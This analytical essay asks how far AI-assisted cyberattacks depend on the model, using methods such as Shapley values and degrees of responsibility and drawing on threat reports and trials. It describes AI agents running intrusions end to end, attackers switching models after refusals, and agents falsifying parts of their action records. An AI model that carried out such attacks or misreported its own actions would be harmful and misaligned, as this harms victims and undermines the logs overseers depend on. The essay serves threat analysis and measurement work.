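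The campaign's low success rate is a more serious problem for the claim that coordination helped. Ars Technica asked whether the attackers would have had more successes with traditional methods that involved people more. Suppose that three of the 30 attacks succeeded and that, without AI, the same operators would have had time for only six targets. At the same success rate of one in ten, they could have expected 0.6 successes, so the campaign would have depended on the model for 80 percent of its successes. But if more careful human work had succeeded against half of the six, they would have had three successes anyway, and the model would have added none despite increasing the number of attempts fivefold.

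Anthropic hasn't published a success rate for similar attacks without AI, so we can't tell which of these possibilities is right. We also don't know how many people the group could have assigned to the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did the work of ten people. A state-sponsored group might have had ten people available, in which case it depended on the model mainly to save labour.

Some of the coordination also came from the scaffolding. To isolate the model's contribution, we would have to compare the campaign with one in which the scaffolding ran the same tools by fixed rules. Katerina Mitrokotsa in effect made this comparison when she suggested that existing tools and scripts could have achieved similar efficiency. Fixed rules would probably have been enough for testing passwords on many machines, but much less useful for deciding which of a company's stolen documents mattered.

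### Why a joint product has no natural division

Even if we knew how every version of the attack would have gone, we might still be unable to divide the actual one between people and AI. If a rectangle is nine metres long and one metre wide, its length accounts for 90 percent of the two sides' combined length, but halving either side halves the area. Macmillan's textbook piece *A geometric analogy to heritability* calls it senseless to attribute one rectangle's area more to its length than to its width.

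Lewontin (1974), writing about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, concluded that we can assign amounts to the causes of a single event only if they act independently. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd.

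If an agent and a person break into separate companies, we can count each one's break-ins, just as we can count the bricks each of the two bricklayers laid. But if an operator supplies a stolen password and an agent uses it to search a network, the result depends on both, as the wall depends on both the mortar mixer and the bricklayer. Counting the agent's commands against the operator's one password is as arbitrary as comparing the volumes of mortar and brick.

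We can still ask what would happen without each cause, but the same case can count toward more than one cause. Rothman and Greenland give made-up rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people a year: 12 among people who both smoke and drink, three among people who only drink, and four among people who only smoke. If these differences are causal, then among people who do both, smoking accounts for nine of the 12 cases, or 75 percent, and alcohol for eight, or 67 percent. The total exceeds 100 percent because some cases required both smoking and drinking.

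The same happens in an attack that people and a model carry out together. Suppose people alone succeed with probability 0.2, the model alone never succeeds, and together they succeed with probability 0.6. Removing the model would eliminate two-thirds of the successes, but removing the people would eliminate all of them, so it would be a mistake to attribute only the remaining third to people.

In *The causal pie model*, Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch (2014) describe a lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a power grid and a source of power. Each is fully necessary, so the lamp has "500% causality". They argue that no necessary cause is more of a cause than another, but that it makes sense to separate outcomes in which a cause played a part from those in which it didn't. An analyst could sort a hundred attacks into those that would have failed without AI and those that would have succeeded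 anyway, and report that 40% needed AI. That percentage would have a clear meaning, but it wouldn't measure the AI's share of any single attack.

Comparing attacks can also show what makes some more successful, just as rectangles can differ in area mainly because they differ in length. But the result depends on which attacks we compare. Rothman and Greenland give the example of yellow shanks, a trait that appears in certain chickens when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and thinks it is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that strain and feeds some of the birds white corn, thinks diet causes it.

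If every group in a study of attacks used the same model, skill would explain most of the differences between them. In a study where the groups were equally skilled and only some had the model, the model would explain most of the differences. Both studies could be correct about the same kind of attack. Lewontin also showed that holding one cause constant can increase the remaining differences. For example, giving every group the same model could widen the gap between experts and novices if the experts use it better.

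*Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) says it is widely accepted that we can't divide credit for one individual's trait between genes and environment. It argues that analysis of variance, the usual statistical method for dividing up differences within a population, is also badly suited to measuring which cause matters more across that population. A large collection of attack reports would therefore not, by itself, solve the problem of dividing credit between AI and people.

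### The Shapley value

Even without a natural division, we can agree on a rule for making one. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the best-known rule in the early 1950s for sharing the gains of a group that works together. If the members join one at a time, each gets credit for how much the result improves when they join. A member's Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order of joining.

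With the probabilities used above, there are two orders:

| Order of joining | People add | The model adds |
|---|---|---|
| People, then the model | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The model, then people | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

People get 0.4 and the model gets 0.2, which add up to the 0.6 they achieve together. The model's part is one-third of the total, whether it took 50 steps or 5,000.

In general, if people alone succeed with probability *p*, the model alone with probability *m*, and both together with probability *b*, the model's credit is

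(*m* + *b* − *p*) ÷ 2

If the model achieves nothing alone, *m* is zero and its credit is (*b* − *p*) ÷ 2. Since *p* can't be negative, the model can never get more than *b* ÷ 2, which is half the credit, even if it carries out 99.9 percent of the steps for someone who would have had no chance without it.

This limit makes sense for sharing credit. When neither party can achieve anything alone, both are equally necessary, so the rule gives them equal credit. Giving the model 90 percent because it issued more commands would repeat the mistake of comparing bricks with mortar.

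However, the Shapley value would be a misleading measure of dependence. The model raises the chance of success for the novice in the earlier table from 0 to 0.6. The model's credit is only 0.3, but removing it would lower the novice's chance by the full 0.6. The other half of the credit goes to the novice, who may have done little more than choose a victim and type one sentence.

The limit also depends on what counts as the model acting alone. If an agent could complete an attack after one typed instruction, an analyst who counts that instruction as human participation would say the model achieves nothing by itself, while one who treats it as merely switching the model on might give the model a 0.3 chance of success alone. The second choice raises the model's credit from 0.2 to 0.35, more than half of 0.6, even though the attack is the same.

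The model's credit also depends on how many parties we count, though no longer on the number of steps. Suppose we count the people who built the scaffolding separately from the operator. The operator alone still has a 0.2 chance of success, and the chance rises to 0.6 only when both the model and the scaffolding are present. Because the additional 0.4 requires all three parties, the rule divides it equally among the operator, the scaffolding's builders and the model. The model's credit falls from 0.2 to about 0.13.

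The Shapley value is no easier to estimate than dependence. Both require knowing how well the attackers would have done without the model, and the Shapley value also requires knowing how well the model would have done without the attackers.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure something different, which is how close a cause came to being decisive. They count the smallest number of other things, *N*, that would have had to be different for the result to depend on that cause. Its degree of responsibility is then

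1 ÷ (*N* + 1)

If a candidate wins an election by six votes to five, changing any one of the winning votes would have changed the result, so *N* is zero and each of those six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other voters would have had to switch before any one vote became decisive, so *N* is five and each voter's degree is 1/6.

When an attack needs both a person and a model and neither can be replaced, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The degrees add up to 2 because this method doesn't divide a fixed total. If a script could have done the model's work, the attack would have depended on the model only if that script had been missing, so the model's degree is 1/2. With four such scripts, it would be 1/5. Dependence is zero in both cases, because removing the model alone would not have changed the outcome. The degree of responsibility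 also reflects how many alternatives the attackers had.

Defenders could use a model's degree of responsibility to work out how many tools they would have to stop. Chockler and Halpern point out that a system in which a component has a degree of 1/3 can survive the simultaneous failure of two such components. By the same reasoning, if a model has a degree of 1/3 because two other tools could do its job, defenders would have to stop all three.

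The result depends on how the analyst describes the events. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. In a simple description, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2. In a more detailed one that records whose rock hit the bottle, it can be 1, because the analyst may hold constant the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit it. The analyst must then imagine that Billy, whose aim is perfect, would have missed an intact bottle. In the same way, an analyst could give the model full responsibility by holding constant the fact that a backup script never ran.

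Another of their examples resembles the "90 percent" claim. One person leaves 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another leaves 100. The porch can bear 999 pounds, so it collapses. Chockler and Halpern give both people a degree of 1/2, although by their own definition it should be 1, since removing either load would have saved the porch. They acknowledge the intuition that the person who left 900 pounds is more responsible, and suggest weighting the causes. But when both loads are necessary, their weighted formula still gives each person a degree of 1. It produces a 90 to 10 split if the porch can bear only 99 pounds. Either load would then have been enough to break it, so the collapse depended on neither person alone.

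In uncertain cases, Chockler and Halpern average the degree of responsibility over the possibilities and call the result the degree of blame. In one example, a farmer's insecticide raises a neighbour's risk of catching a cold from 20 to 30 percent. If the neighbour catches a cold, there is a one in three chance that the insecticide made the difference, so the farmer's expected degree of responsibility is 1/3. Likewise, if a model raised an attack's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.6 and the attack succeeded, the model's expected degree of responsibility is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or two-thirds, assuming the model never spoils an attack that people would have completed without it. The Shapley value gives the model one-third of the credit for the same attack.

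There is some evidence that Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility matches how people judge responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes research by Gerstenberg and Lagnado that used a triangle-counting game to study how people assign responsibility to members of a group. The measure predicted participants' judgements better than asking whether the result would have changed without a given member. Readers may therefore expect a figure for the AI's "responsibility" to fall when other tools were available. But the research does not show how much attackers would lose without a model.

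### Dependence on one model and on any model

Attackers who lose access to one model can often switch to another. Suppose a group has a 60 percent chance of success with its preferred model, 50 percent with the next best and 20 percent with no model. Its dependence on the preferred model is 10 percentage points, while its dependence on having some model is 40 points.

If the two models are equally good, dependence on each falls to zero. Each company could then correctly say that withdrawing its own model would have changed nothing. Adding up their answers would give zero dependence on AI, even though withdrawing both models would have cut the group's chance of success from 60 to 20 percent.

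The Shapley value, by contrast, gives two interchangeable models a credit of about 0.07 each and gives people 0.47. The models' combined credit is 0.13, down from 0.2 when there was only one. People gain credit because they, unlike either model, have no substitute.

In the GTG-1002 report, Anthropic wrote that the case probably reflected "consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models". If that is right, the group could have run much of the campaign on a rival's model, so it depended less on Claude than on AI in general. The operator who attacked hundreds of online retailers moved one program to a different model. This shows that switching was practical, though the two models may not have worked equally well.

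An AI company deciding whether to restrict its own model needs to know how much attackers depend on that model, given what else they can use. A government considering rules for every developer needs to know how much attackers depend on having any model at all. Attackers' dependence on one model falls when a rival releases an equally capable one, even if they keep using the first model for the same share of the steps.

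Switching takes time as well. Some scaffolding accepts any model, so an operator may only have to change a setting and pay another company. A group that has spent months tailoring its instructions to one model may need days to adapt them, and the new model may make mistakes that the group hasn't learned to recognise. If switching delays a two-week campaign by three days but the group still commits the same thefts, its dependence on the original model amounts to a three-day delay.

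## How can dependence on the model be measured?

Measuring how much an attack depended on the model requires estimating how the attack would have gone without it, which nobody can observe. Controlled trials give the strongest evidence, because the researchers decide who gets the model. Events in real attacks, such as an attacker losing the account they use to reach the model, give weaker evidence, and analysts' judgement is weaker still. But trials use practice targets, and for most real attacks the only evidence available is analysts' judgement.

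### Controlled trials

In a controlled trial, researchers randomly choose which participants can use the model. If the groups are large enough, they will have about the same mix of skills, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the model. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. The trial had three practice attacks, each a chain of tasks from start to finish.

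On the easiest attack, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the differences were too small for the researchers to rule out chance.

A small trial can easily fail to find a statistically significant difference even when AI has a real effect. Suppose 12 of 40 novices succeed without AI and 19 of 40 succeed with it. The difference is 17.5 points, but the 95 percent margin of error is about 21 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from slightly negative to nearly 40 points.

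Novices gained most from AI on the first tasks in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them basic skills, or the motivation to continue, rather than helping them at every stage. If so, a novice could need the model to get started and then do many of the later steps alone. The model's share of the steps would then understate the novice's dependence on it.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences weren't statistically significant either, and comparing only the people who finish can mislead. If AI helps weaker participants finish, but slowly, their times make the AI group look slower, even though they would not have finished without AI.

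The trial also measured what people gain from commercial models that sometimes refuse requests. Half of the participants with AI had one refused, and 40 percent of those participants had to follow up at least three times.

The results for the AI group soon went out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running newer models than those in the trial. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. The people in the trial had eight hours and used chatbots.

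The follow-up had no control group, but its results could be compared with the original study's control group, since novices without AI had probably not become much better hackers in a few months. If almost none of them can complete an attack and an agent can do so reliably, a novice's dependence on the agent for that attack is close to 100 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers ran the agent themselves instead of giving it to novices, and one model built on progress another had already made on a target. The targets also had no defenders.

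Even a new version of the same model can change the result. A later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second AISI simulation that no model had finished before.

Other experiments cover one part of an attack. Basque (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, recorded 24 experts and 24 novices doing 109 hours of reverse engineering, which means working out what a finished program does without its source code. Novices understood the software twice as fast with AI, which brought them to the experts' level, but the experts gained almost nothing. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), the research group's own account, reports that experts often lost time when the model confidently described a flaw that didn't exist. The participants sent the model 1,517 queries, and a count of steps would include every answer,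 whether it helped or not.

Comparisons are harder to interpret when access to AI isn't randomly assigned. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports on a contest run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a lot from agents, while less-skilled teams did worse. This seems to contradict the RAND trial, where novices gained most. But the teams with agents may have differed from the others from the start, and directing an agent may take different skills from questioning a chatbot. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) makes an even weaker comparison, between one novice with AI and 29 contestants from the previous year, so the effect of AI can't be separated from that person's talent.

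A better trial would measure both the AI's share of the work and the attackers' dependence on it. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes part of such a trial. During a 24-hour hacking contest, researchers recorded participants' prompts and the models' responses, and ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. Comparing the agents with the participants shows what people add to the model. Randomly assigning some participants to work without AI could also show what the model adds to people, and whether the groups with the highest AI shares gained the most.

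Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) compared Claude models by testing whether they could write exploits for flaws that software makers had already published and patched. These flaws remain dangerous because many owners take weeks to install a patch. The researchers used 18 flaws in the Firefox browser and 21 in Windows, and turned off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models.

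Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits for Firefox and eight for Windows. Opus 4.8, the best of the public models, produced two for Firefox and none for Windows. An attacker with Mythos Preview would have depended on that particular model for most of the exploits. No people took part in the study, so it doesn't show how many a skilled person could have written without any model.

For the human side, Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 published flaws took a month or more to exploit. Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour. But a month between a patch and an exploit isn't necessarily a month of work, since attackers may start late or have other priorities. The Firefox times also use the model's fastest successful attempt at each flaw. A fairer test would be to time human experts working with the same patches and tools.

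### When attackers lose or change their model

In a natural experiment, events outside the researchers' control determine who can use the model. For example, if an AI company closes a group's accounts, investigators could compare the group's attacks before and after. The difference shows the effect of closing the accounts only if nothing else changed at the same time.

Comparing a group's break-ins before and after a ban can overstate the ban's effect. Suppose a group breaks into ten companies in the month before an AI company bans its accounts and four in the month after. If a similar group that kept its accounts went from ten to seven over the same period, perhaps because companies had patched a flaw that both groups used, the ban explains only three of the six fewer break-ins. AI companies may also be most likely to notice a group in an unusually busy month, and the next month would often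 be quieter even without a ban.

Even a well-matched comparison measures the effect of losing one model rather than all AI. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that in AISI tests, open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed models at hacking. A banned group could switch to one of these, and any lasting drop in its success would then reflect the value of having a model about four months more advanced.

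AI companies also tend to lose track of the attackers they ban. A group that disappears from Anthropic's records may have given up or switched to a rival's model. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database of links between AI misuse and malicious cyber activity. Investigators could use it to compare the dates of bans with the dates of attacks that victims reported.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described several cases in which the model changed, though it didn't analyse them as experiments. A group it calls GTG-50021 sold discounted access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Any attackers among those customers were therefore taking part in a blind test. If they did as well as they had with Claude, they didn't depend on Claude in particular. Anthropic doesn't report how they did.

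Stolen API keys could provide a better comparison than bans. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks. If a key's owner cancels it during a routine security check, the date has little to do with how the attack is going, unlike the date of a ban. An analyst would still have to find out how quickly the attacker obtained another key.

Refusals can also show what attackers do without a model's help. In a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the operator attributed claims to anonymous sources instead. The refusal changed what the operation produced but didn't stop it. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal group, tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. These attempts show that the group valued a better model, but they don't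 show how much one would have helped. The group still attacked about 30 AI companies without that model.

### Analysts' judgement and the ARiES score

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic judges uplift, the extra harm attackers do with AI, by roughly how fast attackers work (speed), how many targets they reach (scale) and how far they get (depth). Uplift is the right thing to measure, but Anthropic has to judge what would have happened without AI. For example, it says some of the campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Experienced investigators may be right, but readers can't check the claim without knowing how many operators would have been needed and for how long. The estimate that AI made Aurora's operator 30 to 50 percent faster has the same weakness.

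Anthropic also says it chose the most notable and novel cases, so uplift in these cases may be much higher than in ordinary misuse. Analysts could make judgements of uplift easier to check by asking several experts to estimate separately the chance of success at each stage, with and without the model, and publishing the range of answers.

Anthropic has also developed the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which runs from 0 to 100. It adds points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact. Guru and colleagues added these rather than multiplying them so that a case would still register when one was missing. Multiplying could give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but not yet used it. They describe the score as a measure of how concerning a case is, not a prediction of whether an attack will succeed.

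This makes ARiES useful for deciding whom to investigate first, but unsuitable as a measure of dependence. If each of the three parts can contribute up to a third of the points, a skilled group that steals secrets from a ministry could score almost 67 even if the model only corrected the group's spelling. A large contribution from the model doesn't prove dependence either, because the attackers might have succeeded without the model.

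Guru and colleagues gave each of the 832 banned accounts in their study a risk score. The median account had used 16 ATT&CK techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 and scored 100, but several accounts with low scores had used more than 30. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the score (r = 0.27), accounting for about 7 percent of the variation in scores.

According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the most skilled attackers used only slightly more techniques than the least skilled, averaging about 20 compared with about 16.

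A score can seem to confirm a theory that its makers built into it. Guru and colleagues checked for one form of this circularity by removing technical skill from ARiES. Skill correlated with the rest of the score at only 0.28. The top six accounts stayed in the same order without it, and the rankings of all 832 accounts with and without skill correlated at 0.96. But removing one part of a total usually changes it little. For example, the sum of 12 unrelated, equally weighted items correlates at about 0.96 with the sum of any 11 of them. The check therefore shows that skill doesn't determine the ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking measures uplift.

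The risk scores are circular in other ways too. Accounts that used AI for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for all accounts, and Guru and colleagues call such use the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. They also write that lateral movement is among the activities their scoring weights most heavily, so the weighting may have produced some of the difference. Similarly, they attribute GTG-1002's score to scaffolding that let an agent link the stages of an attack. If they scored the case highly for that reason, the score isn't independent evidence that such scaffolding makes attackers more dangerous.

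The selection of accounts also limits what the study can show. Anthropic included only accounts that it had caught and that had left enough detail to match with ATT&CK. The missing accounts probably include many that used few techniques, and leaving out one end of a range can weaken a correlation. The proportion of accounts rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent between the first and second halves of the year, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Most importantly, the study includes no comparable attackers who worked without AI, so it can't show how much the attackers depended on it.

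### From a share of the work to a gain in speed

A share measured in human-equivalent time, the time a skilled person would have needed, can be used to estimate one kind of dependence, the gain in speed. Suppose an attack would take 100 hours without AI. The AI takes over 90 hours of the work and does it ten times as fast, in nine hours. People still do the other ten hours, so the attack takes 19 hours and runs 5.3 times as fast. In general, if the AI takes over a fraction *f* of the human-equivalent time and does it *k* times as fast, the whole attack runs

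1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *k*)

times as fast. Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. However fast the AI becomes, the work left to people sets a ceiling of 1 ÷ (1 − *f*).

| AI's share of human-equivalent time | Gain if AI is twice as fast | Ten times as fast | 100 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

Raising the AI's share of the work from 80 to 90 percent nearly doubles the gain in speed if the AI is extremely fast, but hardly matters if it is only twice as fast as a person.

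We can't simply apply the formula to Anthropic's estimate for GTG-1002, because Anthropic never said that its 80 to 90 percent was a share of human-equivalent time. The formula also assumes that people and the AI take turns, that the people's remaining work takes as long as before, and that the attackers would have done all the same work without AI.

Changing these assumptions can alter the result considerably. If people need ten more hours to check the AI's output, the attack in the example takes 29 hours and the gain falls from 5.3 to 3.4. If the AI can do all its work while people do theirs, the attack takes ten hours and the gain rises to ten.

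AI can also slow the work down. If the AI in the example worked at half a person's speed, the attack would take 190 hours. In a randomised trial by METR, cited by EURECOM's researchers, experienced software developers were 19 percent slower when they could use early-2025 AI tools, largely because they spent time checking and correcting the output.

The formula also works in reverse. If an attack runs *S* times as fast with AI, the AI must have taken over at least 1 − 1 ÷ *S* of the work, under the same assumptions. The speeds in the RAND trial would imply at least 55 percent for novices and 29 percent for technical participants, though neither speed estimate is reliable. Readers can also use the formula to check whether a published share and speed are consistent. For example, if AI took over 80 percent of the work, the attack can't have run 20 times as fast unless an assumption was wrong.

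### What would others need to check a share?

An outsider needs six pieces of information to recalculate an AI's share of an attack and judge what it means. Anthropic has published only some of them for GTG-1002.

| Information | Why it matters | What Anthropic has published about GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Splitting the AI's work into smaller steps raises its share | No unit in the report, and undefined "tasks" in later testimony |
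| Whole | Preparation and later analysis may not count | "Tactical work", but elsewhere "total effort" and "the campaign" |
| Vantage point | Each type of record misses some of the work | The company saw only the use of Claude |
| Failed steps | Retries can raise the AI's share | Claude often overstated its findings, but no count of failures |
| Human hours | People may work where the AI company can't see them | Minutes of human work in two examples |
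| Comparison case | A share doesn't measure dependence | An estimate that the work would have taken about ten people |

A publisher could give all six in a few sentences. An invented example might read: "During one break-in, the agent issued 900 of the 1,000 commands recorded on the attacker's server, and 300 of the agent's commands failed. The operator spent six hours on the break-in and 40 hours preparing for it. Three experienced testers with the same access and ordinary tools took 25 to 40 hours." Such a statement reveals no technique that another attacker could copy. Aguirre and colleagues go further and recommend that regulators require AI developers to report the uplift their models could provide.

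Some of the evidence behind these numbers has to stay private because it could identify victims or expose customers' data, but an outside auditor could examine it. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to internal tools and systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require limited redactions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

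However, Anthropic's employees can't share customer data with METR. Threat reports rely on records of how customers used Claude, so METR may be unable to check how much of an attack an AI did under this arrangement. By early November 2026, METR had published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models, but no reviews of its threat reports. No AI company appears to have published an outside audit of an AI's share of an attack.

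Audits of other claims show what an audit of an attack might achieve. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version. METR also interviewed Anthropic staff and studied about 11 weeks of internal data to examine how much faster the company is developing its models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It concluded that capabilities were improving around twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was responsible for much of the acceleration. But team members disagreed on some points, and Anthropic's redactions limited the detail they could publish. Like METR, an auditor of an attack could not observe the same work done without AI.

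Auditors also can't assume that an agent's logs are accurate. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their actions, though only on a small scale. Anyone counting steps should therefore compare the transcripts with other evidence, such as Hugging Face's record of the attack.

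Outsiders may not always need to see the transcripts. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes a pilot in which Anthropic gave METR and researchers at Stanford and Oxford aggregate findings from about 250,000 conversations each, without sharing the conversations. An auditor could similarly write a rule for counting steps and have Anthropic apply it to the accounts it has banned. The pilot excluded customers who use Claude through an API, but an audit of attacks would have to include them because some attackers run their agents on stolen API keys.

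## What does the human remainder say about attacks without people?

If AI does 90 percent of an attack, attackers may seem 90 percent of the way to needing no people. Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) come close to arguing this in *BlueSTAR*. They write that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, that people were involved at only four to six decision points, and that the campaign didn't require a skilled human operator.

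But a few decisions can still be hard to get right. The operators may have approved everything without reading it, or the attacks may have worked because of the few decisions they made. Anthropic described the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, so we can't tell from this campaign how unskilled operators would have done.

The AI's share can also rise without people becoming any less necessary. If an agent takes 54 steps and a person gives six approvals, the AI's share is 90 percent. If the agent takes 594 steps instead, its share is 99 percent, but the attack still needs six approvals from a person.

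### Formal and essential approvals

A human approval is a formality if the attack would have gone equally well without it, and essential if the attack would have failed or achieved much less. Suppose two attacks each have 54 AI steps and six human decisions. In the first, the operator approves every proposal without reading it. In the second, the operator rejects one plan that would have set off an alarm and another that relied on an invented password. The AI's share is 90 percent in both, but the second attack might have failed without its operator's decisions.

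To tell such attacks apart, an analyst would need to know how often operators rejected or changed a proposal. If they accepted everything unchanged, the agent would probably have done the same things without asking. But a few decisions aren't enough to establish this. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, no rejections in six decisions is compatible with a true rejection rate as high as 39 percent. No rejections in 150 decisions, or five for each of 30 targets, would lower that limit to 2 percent. Even then, a person might step in at least once in as many as 11 percent of attacks with six approval points.

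The time operators spent looking is weaker evidence. Someone who approves a long report after two seconds hasn't read it, but an hour's delay doesn't show that the operator spent the hour reading, since they may have been doing something else. It would help to know whether operators took longer over the proposals they changed.

The best evidence would come from running the same system against similar targets with no human operator present. An operator who turns on automatic approval overnight creates a rough version of this test. If the attacks go as well at night as during the day, the daytime approvals are probably formalities.

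Some approvals have little to do with the model's competence. A spy agency may want a person to decide whether stealing from a particular ministry is worth the diplomatic risk, even if the attack would succeed. Attackers may keep such approvals however good the models become, so a human share that stays at 10 percent doesn't necessarily mean the models are still too weak.

### The approvals in GTG-1002

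Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 identifies the main approval points but doesn't say how many proposals the operators rejected or changed. The short review times in its two worked examples suggest that the operators did little independent checking at those points.

The examples suggest that some approvals mattered more than others. In the exploitation example, Claude had already confirmed that its exploit worked before the operator reviewed it. The operator therefore probably added little to the exploit's chance of working, but may have judged whether using it was worth the risk of detection.

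In the database example, the operator reviewed Claude's opinion of which data was valuable, and software can't test that opinion as easily. An operator who knew what the group wanted could have noticed when Claude overrated a finding. This review was more likely to be essential, at least for making the stolen data useful.

Anthropic considers false findings to be a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, which also implies that some human checks were essential. But it gives no example of an attack that succeeded only because of a human check, and most of the attacks failed even with people approving the main stages.

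The group kept office hours, which also suggests that the attacks needed people, since the operators could otherwise have left the agents running overnight. But the group may simply have required someone to be present. Anthropic could investigate this by checking whether the agents had usually reached an approval point when their activity stopped for the day.

### Six approval points

Suppose an attack has 54 AI steps and six approval points (the most Anthropic estimated for an attack in GTG-1002), and the attackers let the model make all six decisions. If each decision independently has probability *p* of being good enough for the attack to continue, the model gets through all six with probability *p*⁶.

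| Chance of deciding each point well enough | Gets through all six | Gets through all six with one retry at each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 12% | 57% |
| 0.89 | 50% | 93% |
| 0.95 | 74% | 99% |

With an operator present, the AI does 90 percent of the steps in every row. A reader can't tell from this share alone whether removing the operator would cause about seven in eight attacks to fail, or one in four.

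The retry column assumes that the model detects a bad decision, that the mistake does no lasting damage, and that the second try is as likely to succeed as the first. Under those conditions, recovering from mistakes matters almost as much as avoiding them. The model cannot retry after some mistakes, such as alerting the victim or disabling the attacker's connection.

Decisions are independent if the outcome of one doesn't change the chances at the others. Real decisions are unlikely to be independent, because a model that misunderstands a network early on may keep making mistakes for the same reason. A model with a 0.7 chance of success at each of the six decisions would complete 70 percent of attacks if its mistakes all fell in the same attacks, but it might complete none if they were spread as widely as possible. With a 0.95 chance at each decision, it would complete between 70 and 95 percent,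 so the assumption of independence matters much less for a reliable model.

The operators' reliability also matters. If they have a 90 percent chance of deciding well enough at each of the six points, they get through all six only 53 percent of the time. A model with a 95 percent chance at each point would do better without them.

Whether the attackers need an operator also depends on what they want. A model that gets through all six points 12 percent of the time would succeed at three or four of 30 companies. That may be enough for a criminal who will accept any victim, but not for a spy agency that wants to get into one particular ministry.

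### What has run without people

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real-world cyberattack from end to end. It explained that models couldn't reliably complete long sequences of steps. They ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where the attack stood, and failed to recover from simple errors without human help.

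Evidence of attacks with less human involvement has since accumulated. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a July intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI then traced the intrusion to its own models during an internal evaluation.

Anthropic described several unattended operations in September. GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking espionage group, used 13 agents to collect material on a schedule from websites, including public US military pages. Another program summarised the material and scored its value. No person took part while this ran, but much of the material was public, so collecting it didn't require a break-in.

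The Russian group GTG-20006 used scheduled jobs to renew stolen access tokens and copy files from victims' cloud storage, but a person had made each targeting decision. Ordinary software can also renew a token on a timer without a model deciding anything. Computer worms have spread without an operator since the 1980s, so the absence of a person doesn't by itself show that an AI was making the decisions.

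GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal group, let agents try to break into live web applications without supervision. The agents collected possible weaknesses and passwords in the operator's workspace. The group also had a workflow in which the operator set limits for each target. Anthropic doesn't report the success rates of the two workflows, but comparing them would have given some evidence of what the operator contributed.

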